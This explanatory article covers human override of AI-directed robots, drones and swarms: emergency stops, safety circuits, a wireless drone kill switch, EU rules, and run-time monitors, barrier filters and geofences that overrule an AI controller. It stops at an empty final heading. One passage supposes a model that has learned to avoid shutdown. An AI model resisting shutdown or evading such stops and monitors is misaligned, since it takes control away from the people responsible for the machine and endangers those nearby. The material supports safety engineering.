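# Human override of AI-directed robots, drones and swarms: kill switches, interlocks and their limits

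## How an AI-directed machine is stopped

A human override is any action that takes precedence over the command an AI system has sent to a physical machine, such as a factory arm, a driverless car, a delivery drone or a weapon that selects its own targets. A person may override the command by pressing a button, or a device may do so automatically under rules that people set earlier. The software controlling these machines is increasingly a neural network, whose next output nobody can predict by reading its code. The methods for stopping such machines are older than the networks. Most of the vocabulary comes from factory machinery, where the hazard was a moving part and the person with the button stood a few metres away.

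### From the model to the motor

Take a robot arm that lifts boxes from a conveyor onto a pallet. Camera images and an instruction go into an AI model, and the model returns an action, usually a target position for the hand or the joints. Engineers call this part of the system the policy. It does not drive the motors. A motion controller, which is a smaller and faster program, compares the target with the joint angles that the sensors report and works out how hard each joint should turn. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of AI-driven robotics, give the usual rule, which in words reads:

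torque = stiffness × (target angle − measured angle) + damping × (target speed − measured speed) + a correction for gravity, friction and load

The motor drives, the power electronics between the controller and the motors, convert that torque figure into electric current. The motors and gears convert the current into movement.

These layers run at very different speeds. In one system that Gao and colleagues describe, a planner chose actions for a robot hand ten times a second, while the position controller underneath ran a thousand times a second, making about a hundred corrections per action. Many policies also send their actions in batches. The survey's timings for OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls robot arms, imply roughly eight actions per request. An arm with a full batch waiting can therefore keep moving for a moment after its model has crashed or received a stop command, using an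 out-of-date camera image.

An override can enter this chain at the task, at the motion or at the power supply.

Changing the task means giving the policy a new goal, such as "put the box down and wait". It is the gentlest intervention, because the arm can finish in a sensible posture with nothing in its grip. However, it requires the model, the computer that runs it, the sensors, the controller, the drives and any network in between to be working, and the model must act on the new instruction. Gao and colleagues report that on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test of robot policies, changing the wording of instructions had little effect on the tested models, which suggests that such models often ignore instructions. A stop command given to the policy only in words may therefore fail to stop the machine.

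A person with a handheld control unit, or a backup program, can bypass the AI policy by sending commands directly to the motion controller. This works even if the model is wrong or has stopped running, but the controller, joint sensors, drives and power must all work, and a person who is not next to the machine also needs a working link. There must also be a rule about whose commands take effect. According to the *Safety FAQ* of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard allows only one source to command the arm at a time. While the handheld unit has control, outside programs cannot start any motion, and the unit can always take control back from them. An AI model on a separate computer would be an outside program. The company plans to certify its arms to this edition by January 2027, so the rule describes new products from then on, not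 arms already in use.

Cutting power to a machine's motors works whatever the software is doing. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls this the simplest way to prevent movement while somebody works in a danger zone. Modern drives have a built-in function for it, safe torque off, which stops the supply of energy that produces torque. It needs only a working switch and circuit, plus a brake on an arm that could sag under its own weight. However, nothing can steer the machine once the power is cut. DGUV also notes that disconnection is often impractical, since people sometimes have to clear a fault or set up a machine while it runs. For those cases, drives offer milder functions such as a safely limited speed.

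Almost every dispute about overrides involves the same trade-off. An override that acts further down the chain relies on fewer parts but gives people less control over how the machine comes to rest.

### Emergency stops, interlocks and other terms

An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine at once. The reference text, *Safety of machinery* (2015) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must override every other function in every operating mode and hold until a person deliberately resets it. Resetting must not restart the machine. The person pressing the button must not have to think about the consequences first, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens to the load and how fast to brake.

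Under ISO's standard, an emergency stop is a complementary measure, and a manufacturer may not use it in place of guards and other safeguards. The standard does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

A protective stop also halts motion, but a sensor usually triggers it, for instance when somebody walks through a light beam around the arm. The robot keeps its place in its program so that it can restart easily, according to the glossary of the OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes data standards for factory equipment. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for industrial robots, treats emergency, protective and normal stops as separate functions. It covers only workplaces that are closed to the public and where everyone present is a working adult. Roads and open airspace meet neither condition, and using the factory terms for machines there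 does not mean that fences keep people away from them.

An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless a stated condition holds, such as a gate being closed. The three-position switch on newer handheld units works on the same principle. According to Universal Robots, the arm can move in manual mode only while a person holds the switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the person lets go in surprise or clenches their hand in panic.

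A kill switch stops a machine by cutting its power, whatever its software is doing. It can sit on the machine or at the end of a cord clipped to the operator, but for a machine out of reach, such as a drone in flight, it has to work by remote control. People also use the term for nearly any means of shutting something down, including a software command. Arguments about kill switches often go wrong by treating a software command as equivalent to cutting the power, when the command works only if the software carries it out.

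A watchdog timer can stop a machine without anyone pressing a button. It counts down, and working software restarts the count at regular intervals. If the software freezes, the count reaches zero and the timer triggers a stop. A heartbeat applies the same idea to a communication link. One side repeats a signal at a fixed rate, and if the signal stops, the link or the sender has failed. Gao and colleagues judge that heartbeat checks are useful and need few resources, but can't detect whether the machine is doing the right thing. For example, a robot that picks up the wrong cup still sends its heartbeats on time.

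All of these devices should bring the machine to a safe state, which the OPC Foundation defines as a defined state of the robot that is free of hazards. Someone has to decide beforehand what that state is, which is easier for an arm on a factory floor (motionless, brakes on) than for a car in a tunnel or a drone above a crowd.

### Stop categories on one arm

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. Suppose a robot arm is swinging a ten-kilogram box sideways when the stop is triggered.

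In a category 0 stop, a robot arm's motors lose power immediately. The arm no longer follows its planned path, and momentum, friction and the brakes determine where it ends up. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control, and the power goes off once the arm is still. A category 2 stop slows the arm the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold a load in the air and work can resume quickly.

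On Universal Robots' arms, the red emergency-stop button triggers a category 1 stop, because motors under control can brake the arm in an orderly way. A light curtain or scanner triggers category 2. Category 0, the harshest, is for faults in the safety system itself. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* gives the example of a cut wire in the emergency-stop circuit, which makes the arm drop its power even if nobody has pressed the button. Engineers call this fail-safe. A controlled stop depends on the robot's electronics, which are no longer reliable after a fault in the safety system.

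According to Gao and colleagues' summary, the standard generally requires a category 0 or 1 emergency stop, but it allows an exception where keeping the power on avoids a further hazard and the machine monitors its own standstill. Their survey explains that such exceptions exist because removing power can release a load, and freezing a walking robot in mid-stride can make it fall. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, a magnet that clamps a workpiece in place, which may have to stay on while everything around it stops.

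A stop may also cover less of the machine than the person pressing the button assumes. Universal Robots warns that its robot arm's safety system does not protect or monitor the tool at the end of the arm. If the tool is a saw, the company that assembles the complete installation has to make sure the saw stops too.

### How far a machine travels before it stops

A machine keeps moving while a person notices the problem and reacts, while the stop signal travels to it, and while it responds to the signal and brakes to a halt.

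stopping distance = speed × (human reaction time + transmission delay + actuation delay) + braking distance

With steady braking, the braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. In an invented but ordinary example, a warehouse vehicle moves at 2 metres per second, the person takes one second to react, and the link and the brakes take a tenth of a second each. The vehicle covers 2.4 metres before it begins to slow, 2 of them while the person reacts. Braking at 2 metres per second squared adds 1 metre, for a total of 3.4 metres. At double the speed, the total is 8.8 metres. If a sensor that reacts in a tenth of a second replaces the person, the slower vehicle stops in 1.6 metres.

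To judge whether an automatic stop is fast enough, Gao and colleagues add up the time for sensing, preparing the data, running the model, waiting in queues, crossing the network and moving the actuator. They compare the total with a physical deadline, after which a response no longer helps. The probability of missing that deadline must stay below a tolerated level while the system is under its real workload. A good average response time is weak evidence of safety, because the machine can hit somebody if a single response is too slow.

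Designers can also limit a robot's stopping distance in advance. The safety functions that Universal Robots lists include limits on the time and distance the arm needs to come to rest. Someone who knows how far away the nearest person stands can set these limits accordingly.

### From one machine to a swarm

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves, so a person directs the group rather than each member. In a centrally coordinated swarm, one computer plans for all the robots and can send them a stop command. This is convenient, but if that computer fails, the command cannot go out. In a distributed swarm, each robot reacts to its neighbours and to shared goals. The swarm can survive the loss of any one member because no single robot controls it, but this also means there is no obvious place from which to stop it.

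*The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) describes two ways for one operator to steer a drone swarm. Under direct control, the operator pilots a leader drone, and the others position themselves around it using simple spacing rules. Under indirect control, the operator sets a goal, for example by painting a region on a digital map, and the swarm determines which drones patrol where and which return to recharge. The paper recommends direct control for short manoeuvres and indirect control for missions that last hours or days. Neither method is an emergency stop, because the followers gather around a halted leader and stay in the air, and a new goal takes effect only as fast as the swarm can work out how to carry it out.

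The members of a swarm also move in response to one another. Saffre and colleagues calculate what happens when two drones hovering 100 metres apart are ordered to hold a distance of 50 metres. The drones fly towards each other at up to 10 metres per second, overshoot, back away and overshoot again, so the gap keeps swinging between 40 and 60 metres. With half the acceleration, it swings between 30 and 70. Real swarms would use better rules than this deliberately simple pair, but stopping one member of a formation will still make its neighbours respond.

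Factory practice for emergency stops does not readily extend to swarms. ISO ties each emergency stop to a span of control, a section of machinery that the designer fixes in advance. A swarm that gains and loses members during a mission has no such fixed section, so somebody must decide whether the button stops one drone, a group or every drone in the air, and each machine must be able to determine whether the command applies to it.

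### Where the person stands

The same machine can give its operator very different amounts of control. Under management by consent, the machine proposes each action and does nothing until a person approves it. Under management by exception, the machine acts on preset criteria unless a person vetoes the action. Military writers describe the human in these arrangements as "in the loop" and "on the loop", respectively. Saffre and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators of drone swarms performed better when they could veto actions than when they had to approve each one. That result concerns performance at the control task and does not show how many bad decisions the operators would have caught.

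A person is "out of the loop" when they can no longer intervene. The designer may have left out any means of recall, the link may have failed, or the action may happen faster than a human can react. During a single flight, an operator can approve a drone's launch, monitor its cruise and then fall out of the loop when the signal is lost. A formal power to veto an action is useful only if the operator has time to use it. Gao and colleagues conclude that when a handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait until the human takes over.

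### Four views on the last word

People who work on these machines disagree about which override should be the last resort. Some want a hardware switch outside the AI that cuts power without depending on any of the software it is meant to override. Others prefer an automatic monitor, a program simple enough to verify, that reacts faster than any person and replaces any AI command that would break a safety limit. A third group, concerned mainly with weapons, holds that a human must be able to abort every use of force until the last possible moment. A fourth group relies on limits set before launch on where the machine may go, how long it may operate and what it may act against, because there may be nobody who can reach it after launch.

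## The case for a hardware stop outside the AI

Machine-safety engineers plan for the case in which none of the AI's software can be trusted when someone needs to stop the machine. The model may have misread the scene, its computer may have frozen, or an intruder may be sending the commands. A stop signal that passes through any of that software can fail for the same reason the machine became dangerous, so engineers want the signal from the stop button to reach the motor without passing through the AI's software.

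The argument for a hardware stop is mostly that people can check it more thoroughly than they can check the AI. A relay, an electrically operated switch, can stick closed, stick open or respond late, and has few other ways to fail. Engineers can list those faults, measure how often they occur and add a circuit that detects them. They can't test a camera-driven policy as completely, because it can receive more different images than anyone could test, and a good record on past images doesn't firmly limit what it will do with the next one. A hardware stop also works without anyone knowing why the AI went wrong. Opening the same contact stops a machine with a faulty camera and a machine whose model has learned to avoid shutdown, provided that nothing the model can control can close the contact again.

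### The circuit behind the red button

On a typical industrial robot, the emergency-stop button opens two electrical contacts. Each contact is on a separate circuit, called a channel, wired to a safety relay, a unit that compares the two channels. The machine can run only while both channels carry current. If one contact jams, or one wire gets pinched against a live cable, the other channel still stops the machine.

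The safety relay compares the two duplicate channels because a fault in one could otherwise stay hidden for years, until a fault in the other disabled the stop altogether. If only one channel opens, something has failed, and the relay blocks a restart until somebody repairs it. Many safety relays also send short test pulses down each wire to detect a short circuit between the two.

At the motor end, the traditional design puts two contactors (heavy switches for motor current) in series in the supply line, so that either can cut the power alone. Because a contactor's main contacts can weld together, each contactor has a small extra contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that lets the safety relay detect whether they opened.

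Safe torque off does the same job inside the drive. A robot's motor turns because transistors switch current through its windings in a rotating pattern. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals to the transistors, usually along two separate paths. Without the pattern, the motor produces no torque, even if the drive's processor is still commanding full speed. The function acts quickly and has no contacts to wear out. However, the drive stays connected to the mains and holds stored charge, so safe torque off doesn't make the machine safe for electrical work.

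The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), separately requires machines to have clearly marked isolators that disconnect them from every energy source for repair work. The isolators must be lockable if reconnection could endanger anyone, or if the operator can't see from every accessible point that the energy is still off. Some circuits may stay live, for instance to hold a part in place, if the manufacturer protects the operator in another way.

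### Guards, grips and resets

Some hardware stops work without anyone pressing a button. The Machinery Regulation requires an interlocked guard, such as a gate in a robot's fence, to prevent dangerous functions from starting until it is closed and to trigger a stop whenever it is open. If someone could reach the danger before it has ended, the guard must also stay locked until it has. For example, if a saw blade takes ten seconds to run down and a worker can open the gate and reach in within two, an interlock without a lock would trigger the stop on time but still let the worker touch a moving blade. The AI policy plays no part in the interlock, so if it sends a movement command while the gate is open, the drives will not carry it out.

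Some work, such as teaching the robot a new position, requires a person to stand inside the fence with the power on. Two kinds of control then replace the gate. A hold-to-run control moves the machine only while somebody presses it. An enabling switch, such as the three-position switch on handheld units, only permits movement that another control commands.

The change from normal production to this kind of work also needs protection, because a robot that switched back to automatic operation could move at full speed beside the person. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary of the robot standard by the American National Standards Institute, describes a mode selector that locks in each position and allows only one operating mode per position. Access codes can replace a key.

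It is good practice to put the manual reset control outside the fence, where the person using it can see that nobody is still inside. An annex of ISO's 2025 robot standard covers ways to build reset and restart functions. On an AI-directed machine, the logic of a hardware stop also requires that the model have no way to operate the reset. The designer should also have the system clear any actions the model queued before the stop, since the model calculated them before anyone had walked in.

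### Circuits that fail towards stopping

The emergency-stop circuits described so far carry current while the machine runs and interrupt it to stop the machine. They are fail-safe because a broken wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply also interrupts the current. The brakes on many robot arms follow the same principle, with springs that apply them and electricity that holds them off. The EU's Machinery Regulation makes the principle law for interlocked guards, requiring that a missing or failed component either prevent the dangerous function from starting or stop it.

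The opposite design needs power to stop the machine. Current flows only when somebody gives the stop command, so a broken wire can go unnoticed until an emergency, when the command has no effect. Engineers still choose this design where an accidental activation would do harm. Gas fire-extinguishing systems, for example, commonly need power to release their gas, so that a cut cable does not flood an occupied room. Such a circuit needs its own reserve battery, as well as a small monitoring current through the wire to reveal a break before the circuit is needed.

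Faults can still occur in both designs, but a circuit that stops the machine when it loses power turns most of them into unwanted stops, which people notice at once. An unwanted stop means some lost production for a fenced robot arm, but it may destroy a drone in flight.

### How often a stop may fail

Two standards set numerical targets for safety circuits. ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machines, grades them by performance level from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. Both scales are based on dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to act when needed. The scales match at the levels most often discussed for robots. The last two columns below are calculated assuming that the machines run day and night.

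| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures on one machine | Failures a year among 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance level d, SIL 2 | one in ten million to one in a million | about 114 to 1,140 years | about 9 to 88 |
| Performance level e, SIL 3 | one in a hundred million to one in ten million | about 1,140 to 11,400 years | about 1 to 9 |

A dangerous failure can lead to injury only if an emergency occurs before the circuit's self-checks or a maintenance test reveals the fault.

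The figures apply to the whole chain from the button to the motor, and the failure rates of the parts add up. If a button circuit, a safety relay and a drive each have 0.4 dangerous failures per million hours, each part qualifies for level d, but the chain has a rate of 1.2 and does not. Adding a part makes a stop less reliable unless the part is a true backup, which is one reason machine-safety engineers prefer stops with few components.

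The 2011 edition of ISO's industrial robot standard made performance level d with a two-channel structure the default. The 2025 edition sets these requirements by dividing robots into two classes, and it prescribes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert.

An AI policy has no comparable parts list from which to calculate a failure rate. A circuit rated at level e will almost certainly respond when somebody presses the button, but the rating doesn't cover whether the person will press it in time or whether the machine will be safe once it has stopped.

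### When both channels share a fault

Two-channel circuits have low failure rates only if the channels fail independently. Suppose each channel fails 1% of the times it is needed, a simple figure that is far worse than a real safety circuit's. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared cable duct. A common method of estimation adds the shared failures to the coincidences:

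chance that both fail = shared fraction × p + ((1 − shared fraction) × p)²

Here p is the chance that one channel fails. The first term is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. The second is 0.0095 squared, about 0.009%. The total is about 0.06%, six times the figure for independent channels, and most of it comes from the shared cause.

Adding a third channel that the shared cause would also disable lowers the total only from 0.06% to 0.05%. Better components reduce the risk, but by less than they would if the channels failed independently. With channels that fail on only 0.1% of occasions, both fail together on about 0.005%, which is fifty times the figure for independent channels. The effective remedy is to separate the channels, for example by running the cables along different routes or buying the two contactors from different makers. ISO 13849 has a points checklist for such measures, and a two-channel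 design needs at least 65 points out of 100.

The same reasoning applies to whether a stop is really outside the AI. A stop button on a tablet and another on a web page are one channel if both send their commands through the robot's main computer. A separate stop relay that needs power from the AI computer's battery to act will fail whenever the battery does.

### The Army's kill switch for eight drones

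A hardware stop is difficult to use on drones because the operator cannot run a wire to them and cutting the power makes them fall. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes the US Army Research Laboratory's attempt to build one. The laboratory tests groups of drones at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where each drone used to have its own operator and safety observer, an arrangement that takes too many people for a swarm. An operator may also be unable to tell which drone has failed, and several may fail at once. The laboratory wanted one person to be able to disable a single drone or all of them. It accepted that disabled drones would crash, because it preferred a wrecked drone to one that left the test area, endangered people and was perhaps recovered by the wrong people.

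Each drone carries a small box with a microcontroller, a radio, its own battery and a relay. The relay sits in the power line to the flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone stable. The box does not depend on the flight controller, so it can disable the drone even after that computer has failed. On the ground, the operator has a numbered switch for each drone, a kill-all switch that overrides everything else, and a switch that closes the relays again.

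Unlike an ordinary stop button, the system also shows the operator whether a kill command is likely to work and, afterwards, whether the box has confirmed it. The ground station broadcasts a heartbeat request about 6.7 times a second, and each box answers with its number. When a box has missed 15 requests, which takes a little over two seconds, its light on the panel goes out. After a kill command, the box opens its relay and sends back a confirmation that turns on a second light.

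The design differs from factory practice in that the kill switch is not fail-safe, as the term is used here. If the box loses its power or its radio link, the relay stays closed, so the drone keeps flying and nobody can use the switch to bring it down. Marshall and Everson intended this because they did not want a fault in the safety equipment to destroy a healthy drone.

Their tests show why the choice was tempting. They drove one box in a truck across an open field, up to 664 metres from the ground station. The heartbeat held over the whole distance, but until they adjusted the antenna it dropped out several times, for up to a few seconds. A relay that opened whenever the heartbeat stopped could have brought down a drone each time. The stop command worked within a fraction of a second.

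A bench test with all eight boxes was similarly fast, although it used lamps instead of relays. The confirmations were less reliable because the ground radio might receive only some of the replies, perhaps four, when all eight boxes answered at once. The lights therefore lagged behind the actual stops. The radio also crashed if more than twenty longer messages arrived together. Marshall and Everson avoided the crashes by shrinking every message to a single byte, which leaves no room for proof of who sent it. They recommend a different radio for any later version.

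Another field test used a real drone on the ground with its rotors turning. The relay cut power to the flight controller almost immediately, but the rotors kept spinning for about 2.5 seconds because the motor controllers had a separate power supply that the kill switch did not cut. Marshall and Everson judged the delay probably acceptable for their purposes. At 10 metres per second, however, a drone would travel 25 metres in that time, with no working flight controller to keep it level. Anyone relying on a kill switch therefore needs to check which components lose power when it is triggered.

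The kill switch never stopped a drone in flight during these tests. Marshall and Everson expected the radio link to work better in the air than along the ground, but they had not verified this and advised checking it before anyone relied on the system. The experiment is good evidence that cheap, separate hardware can stop several machines quickly over a working link, but weak evidence about emergencies in the air, such as the one at Goodwood in southern England in July 2019, when a large demonstration drone's kill switch failed to stop it. The eight boxes also share one ground station and one radio band, so a fault in either would disable all eight kill switches together.

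### What the robot standard and EU law require

ISO 10218 contains the most detailed rules for stopping robots, but it applies to only some robots. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer delivers it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including tools and fences. Besides emergency and protective stops, Part 1 covers limiting the stopping time, measuring the stopping distance, and moving a robot without drive power, which may be necessary to free someone trapped by a stopped arm. The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety.

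ISO (2025) excludes military, law-enforcement, airborne, space and underwater uses from Part 2. ANSI notes that designers of other robots can use the standard's safety principles. Doing so would be voluntary, and a maker of armed drones could not cite the standard as proof that its stop was adequate.

European law is changing. Article 14 of the AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes AI used for safety in certain regulated products. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people responsible can disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and can interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Both duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't require the stop to be independent of the AI. A software command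 that reliably led to a safe state could therefore satisfy it, though machine-safety engineers would want more than that.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, left these provisions unchanged but altered when and where they apply. The high-risk rules, which were generally due to apply from August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

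The more important change for factory robots is that Article 14 will not apply to them directly, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements have no direct effect. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explainer from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, says this should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that strict rules for AI safety components are necessary because workers can die when one fails.

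That objection is strongest where an AI system itself does the protecting, for example by recognising people near a robot. It applies less to a hardware stop, because the Machinery Regulation's rules on guards and isolators make no exception for machines that contain AI. The regulation also keeps the older Machinery Directive's general requirement for emergency-stop devices. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, well before the new AI requirements are due. How much Article 14's stop provision will add for machinery depends on what the Commission writes.

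The Machinery Regulation does not cover most of the machines that people have in mind when they call for a kill switch. It excludes weapons, machinery built specially for military or police purposes, and aircraft as means of transport, while ordinary motor vehicles fall under other legislation.

### The objection that a hardware stop is too blunt

Critics call a power cut too blunt for machines that work among people, because it can make a machine drop its load or a walking robot fall over. Marshall and Everson partly agree. They call their method a hard kill because the drone cannot recover. Even if the operator restores power in mid-air, the flight controller restarts but will not run the motors. They wanted a later version to offer a "soft kill", which would force the drone down but let it make a controlled landing.

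Defenders of the hardware stop reply that it is the last of several layers. The policy should avoid danger, a speed limit or monitor should catch most of its mistakes, and an ordinary stop should deal with most of the rest. A person cuts the power only when these have failed or when there is no time to find out. At that point, dropping a box may do less harm than leaving the machine running with nobody in control. ISO likewise treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards, never a substitute for them.

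A category 1 stop combines gentle braking with a power cut. In a common arrangement, the stop signal commands the drive to brake and starts a separate safety timer. The power goes off when the timer runs out, even if the drive has not responded. In the worst case, the machine stays under faulty control until then. With a half-second timer, a warehouse vehicle moving at 2 metres per second could travel another metre before the cut.

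This answers the objection for machines that are safe at rest with their brakes on, but not for a drone, which needs something to control its landing. The obvious candidate is the flight controller, which is the computer the Army's kill switch was built to bypass. A second, simpler autopilot with its own sensors could take over, but then the last layer contains software again, and somebody has to show that the software works.

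## The case for an automatic monitor that overrules the AI

Supporters of an automatic monitor want a second, simpler controller to take over whenever the AI is about to break a safety limit. A flying drone or a walking robot would then keep running instead of having its power cut. Supporters argue that engineers can verify a small program even when they can't verify a neural network, and that danger often develops faster than a person can react.

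*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial by US Air Force and university researchers, opens with a May 2016 incident over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed the student three times to recover, but the only person who could carry out the order was unconscious. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

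The other half of the argument is that testing alone is an impractical way to show that an AI controller is safe enough. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if it occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Gao and colleagues give the rule that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3 divided by n, with 95% confidence. Showing that an AI controller meets the aviation figure would therefore take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Retraining the network would undermine the result.

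A monitor avoids this problem because engineers verify the limits on the AI's commands rather than the AI itself. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the AI grows more complex and need not be repeated when the AI changes. They still want some evidence that the AI is safe, and regard the monitor as an addition to that evidence.

### How run-time assurance works

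Engineers call this kind of design run-time assurance because it checks the machine's behaviour during operation as well as beforehand. During operation, the system repeats these checks many times a second.

The untrusted controller, here the AI policy, proposes a command. The monitor reads the machine's position and speed from its sensors and predicts where that command would take it one step later. It can also check the command's age. Gao and colleagues recommend an expiry time for each batch of actions, so a robot does not carry out a plan based on an old camera image.

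The monitor then checks whether the backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from the predicted position. This is stricter than checking whether anything is wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only the conditions from which the machine can keep avoiding an accident.

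The backup controller usually has one simple job, such as braking a ground vehicle to a halt or keeping a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air, circling in a clear area.

Under the switching rule, the monitor passes the AI's command through unchanged if the backup could still rescue the machine one step later. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. If the machine starts in the safe set and each step keeps it there, it never leaves, whatever the AI proposes. This short argument makes the design attractive, but it holds only if the predictions are right.

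A return rule sets when the AI gets control back. The simplest rule returns control as soon as the danger has passed, but the AI may then propose the same bad command again. Control can switch rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Chattering wears out motors and jolts passengers. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the end of a fixed delay or a person's approval. Auto GCAS holds its recovery until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

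The classic version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. Engineers certify its backup controller and switching logic before the system runs, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). The Boeing 777 airliner uses a similar arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within limits that suited the simpler design.

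A machine may be too complicated for anyone to write a simple, certified backup. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that the backup can be unverified too, even a neural network, if a checker tests its plans during operation. The system accepts a new command only if the backup has produced a complete escape route and the checker has found it safe. It stores that route, and if the next plan fails the check, the machine follows the stored one. In simulations, this prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the checker and its model of how the machine moves.

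### Braking for a person 15 metres ahead

Suppose a driverless vehicle can brake at 5 metres per second squared and its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds. At 10 metres per second, it travels 2 metres during the delay and 10 while braking, so it needs 12 metres to stop. At 12 metres per second, it needs 16.8 metres (2.4 plus 14.4).

If a person is 15 metres ahead and the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, it can stop with 3 metres to spare, so the monitor does not intervene. If the AI then commands 12 metres per second, the monitor must refuse, because the vehicle could no longer stop in time. The limit at this distance is about 11.3 metres per second.

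The result is worse if the vehicle is already doing 12 metres per second when the person steps out 15 metres ahead. The monitor brakes at once, but the vehicle still hits the person at about 4.2 metres per second, or 15 kilometres per hour. The monitor would have had to detect the person at least 16.8 metres away to prevent the collision. If a remote operator took one second to react instead, the vehicle would hit the person at 11.7 metres per second.

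### Control barrier functions

A monitor that can only switch to full braking will do so at the last moment. A control barrier function produces a more gradual response by limiting how fast the machine may use up its safety margin. The designer writes the margin as a number, b, which is positive while the machine is safe and falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. Every command must then satisfy this condition:

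rate of change of b ≥ −κ × b

The designer chooses the constant κ (kappa). The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the AI proposed.

In a simple example that ignores the brake delay, the AI commands the vehicle's speed and the margin is the gap between the vehicle and a stationary person. The gap shrinks at the vehicle's speed, so the condition limits that speed to κ times the gap. With κ at 0.25 per second, the vehicle may travel at up to 10 metres per second when it is 40 metres away, 5 when it is 20 metres away and 2 when it is 8 metres away. It brakes at half its capacity at first and more gently after that.

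This smoother ride requires the filter to intervene earlier, at 40 metres instead of the switching monitor's 12. A larger κ lets the vehicle get closer before it slows down, but the brakes limit how large κ can be. With κ at 1, the vehicle could continue at 10 metres per second until it was 10 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, twice what its brakes can deliver.

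That failure illustrates one of the conditions that Gao and colleagues attach to the method. The machine must start in the safe set, the model of its motion must be accurate, the required commands must be physically possible, and the computer must deliver them on time. The simple formula also assumes that the AI commands a speed. If it commands motor torque, which changes the speed only gradually, the designer needs a more complex formula. Near the edge of the safe set, there may be no command that satisfies every constraint, so the filter needs a fallback.

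Engineers disagree about which method is better. Hobbs and colleagues say barrier filters produce smooth output but usually need more computing power than switching. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a weakness of safety filters and favors Simplex for small onboard computers.

### Geofences

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a machine may not cross. It stops a drone only if a monitor compares the drone's position with the boundary and replaces any command that would take the drone across. The calculation is similar to the one in the braking example, with the fence in place of the person.

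The monitor has to act well before the drone reaches the boundary. A drone that can hover needs 40 metres to stop if it is flying at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to turn. At the same speed and a 30-degree bank, its turning radius is about 71 metres, so if it is heading straight at the boundary, it must start turning at least that far away. Both distances must be increased to allow for wind, delay and errors in the measured position.

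Two monitors on one aircraft can also require opposite manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and about to cross its geofence. If the two monitors are separate programs, the system may deal with the more urgent danger first, avoiding the ground but crossing the fence. A single integrated program could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs much more to develop. Somebody therefore has to rank the rules before the flight. In most places avoiding the ground should come first, but the choice is harder if the fence separates the drone from an airport's approach path.

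A geofence does not limit what the AI does inside it. If the fence fails to contain a drone, the people in charge may want to end the flight deliberately, but they can do so only if their command reaches the drone.

### The record of ground-collision avoidance

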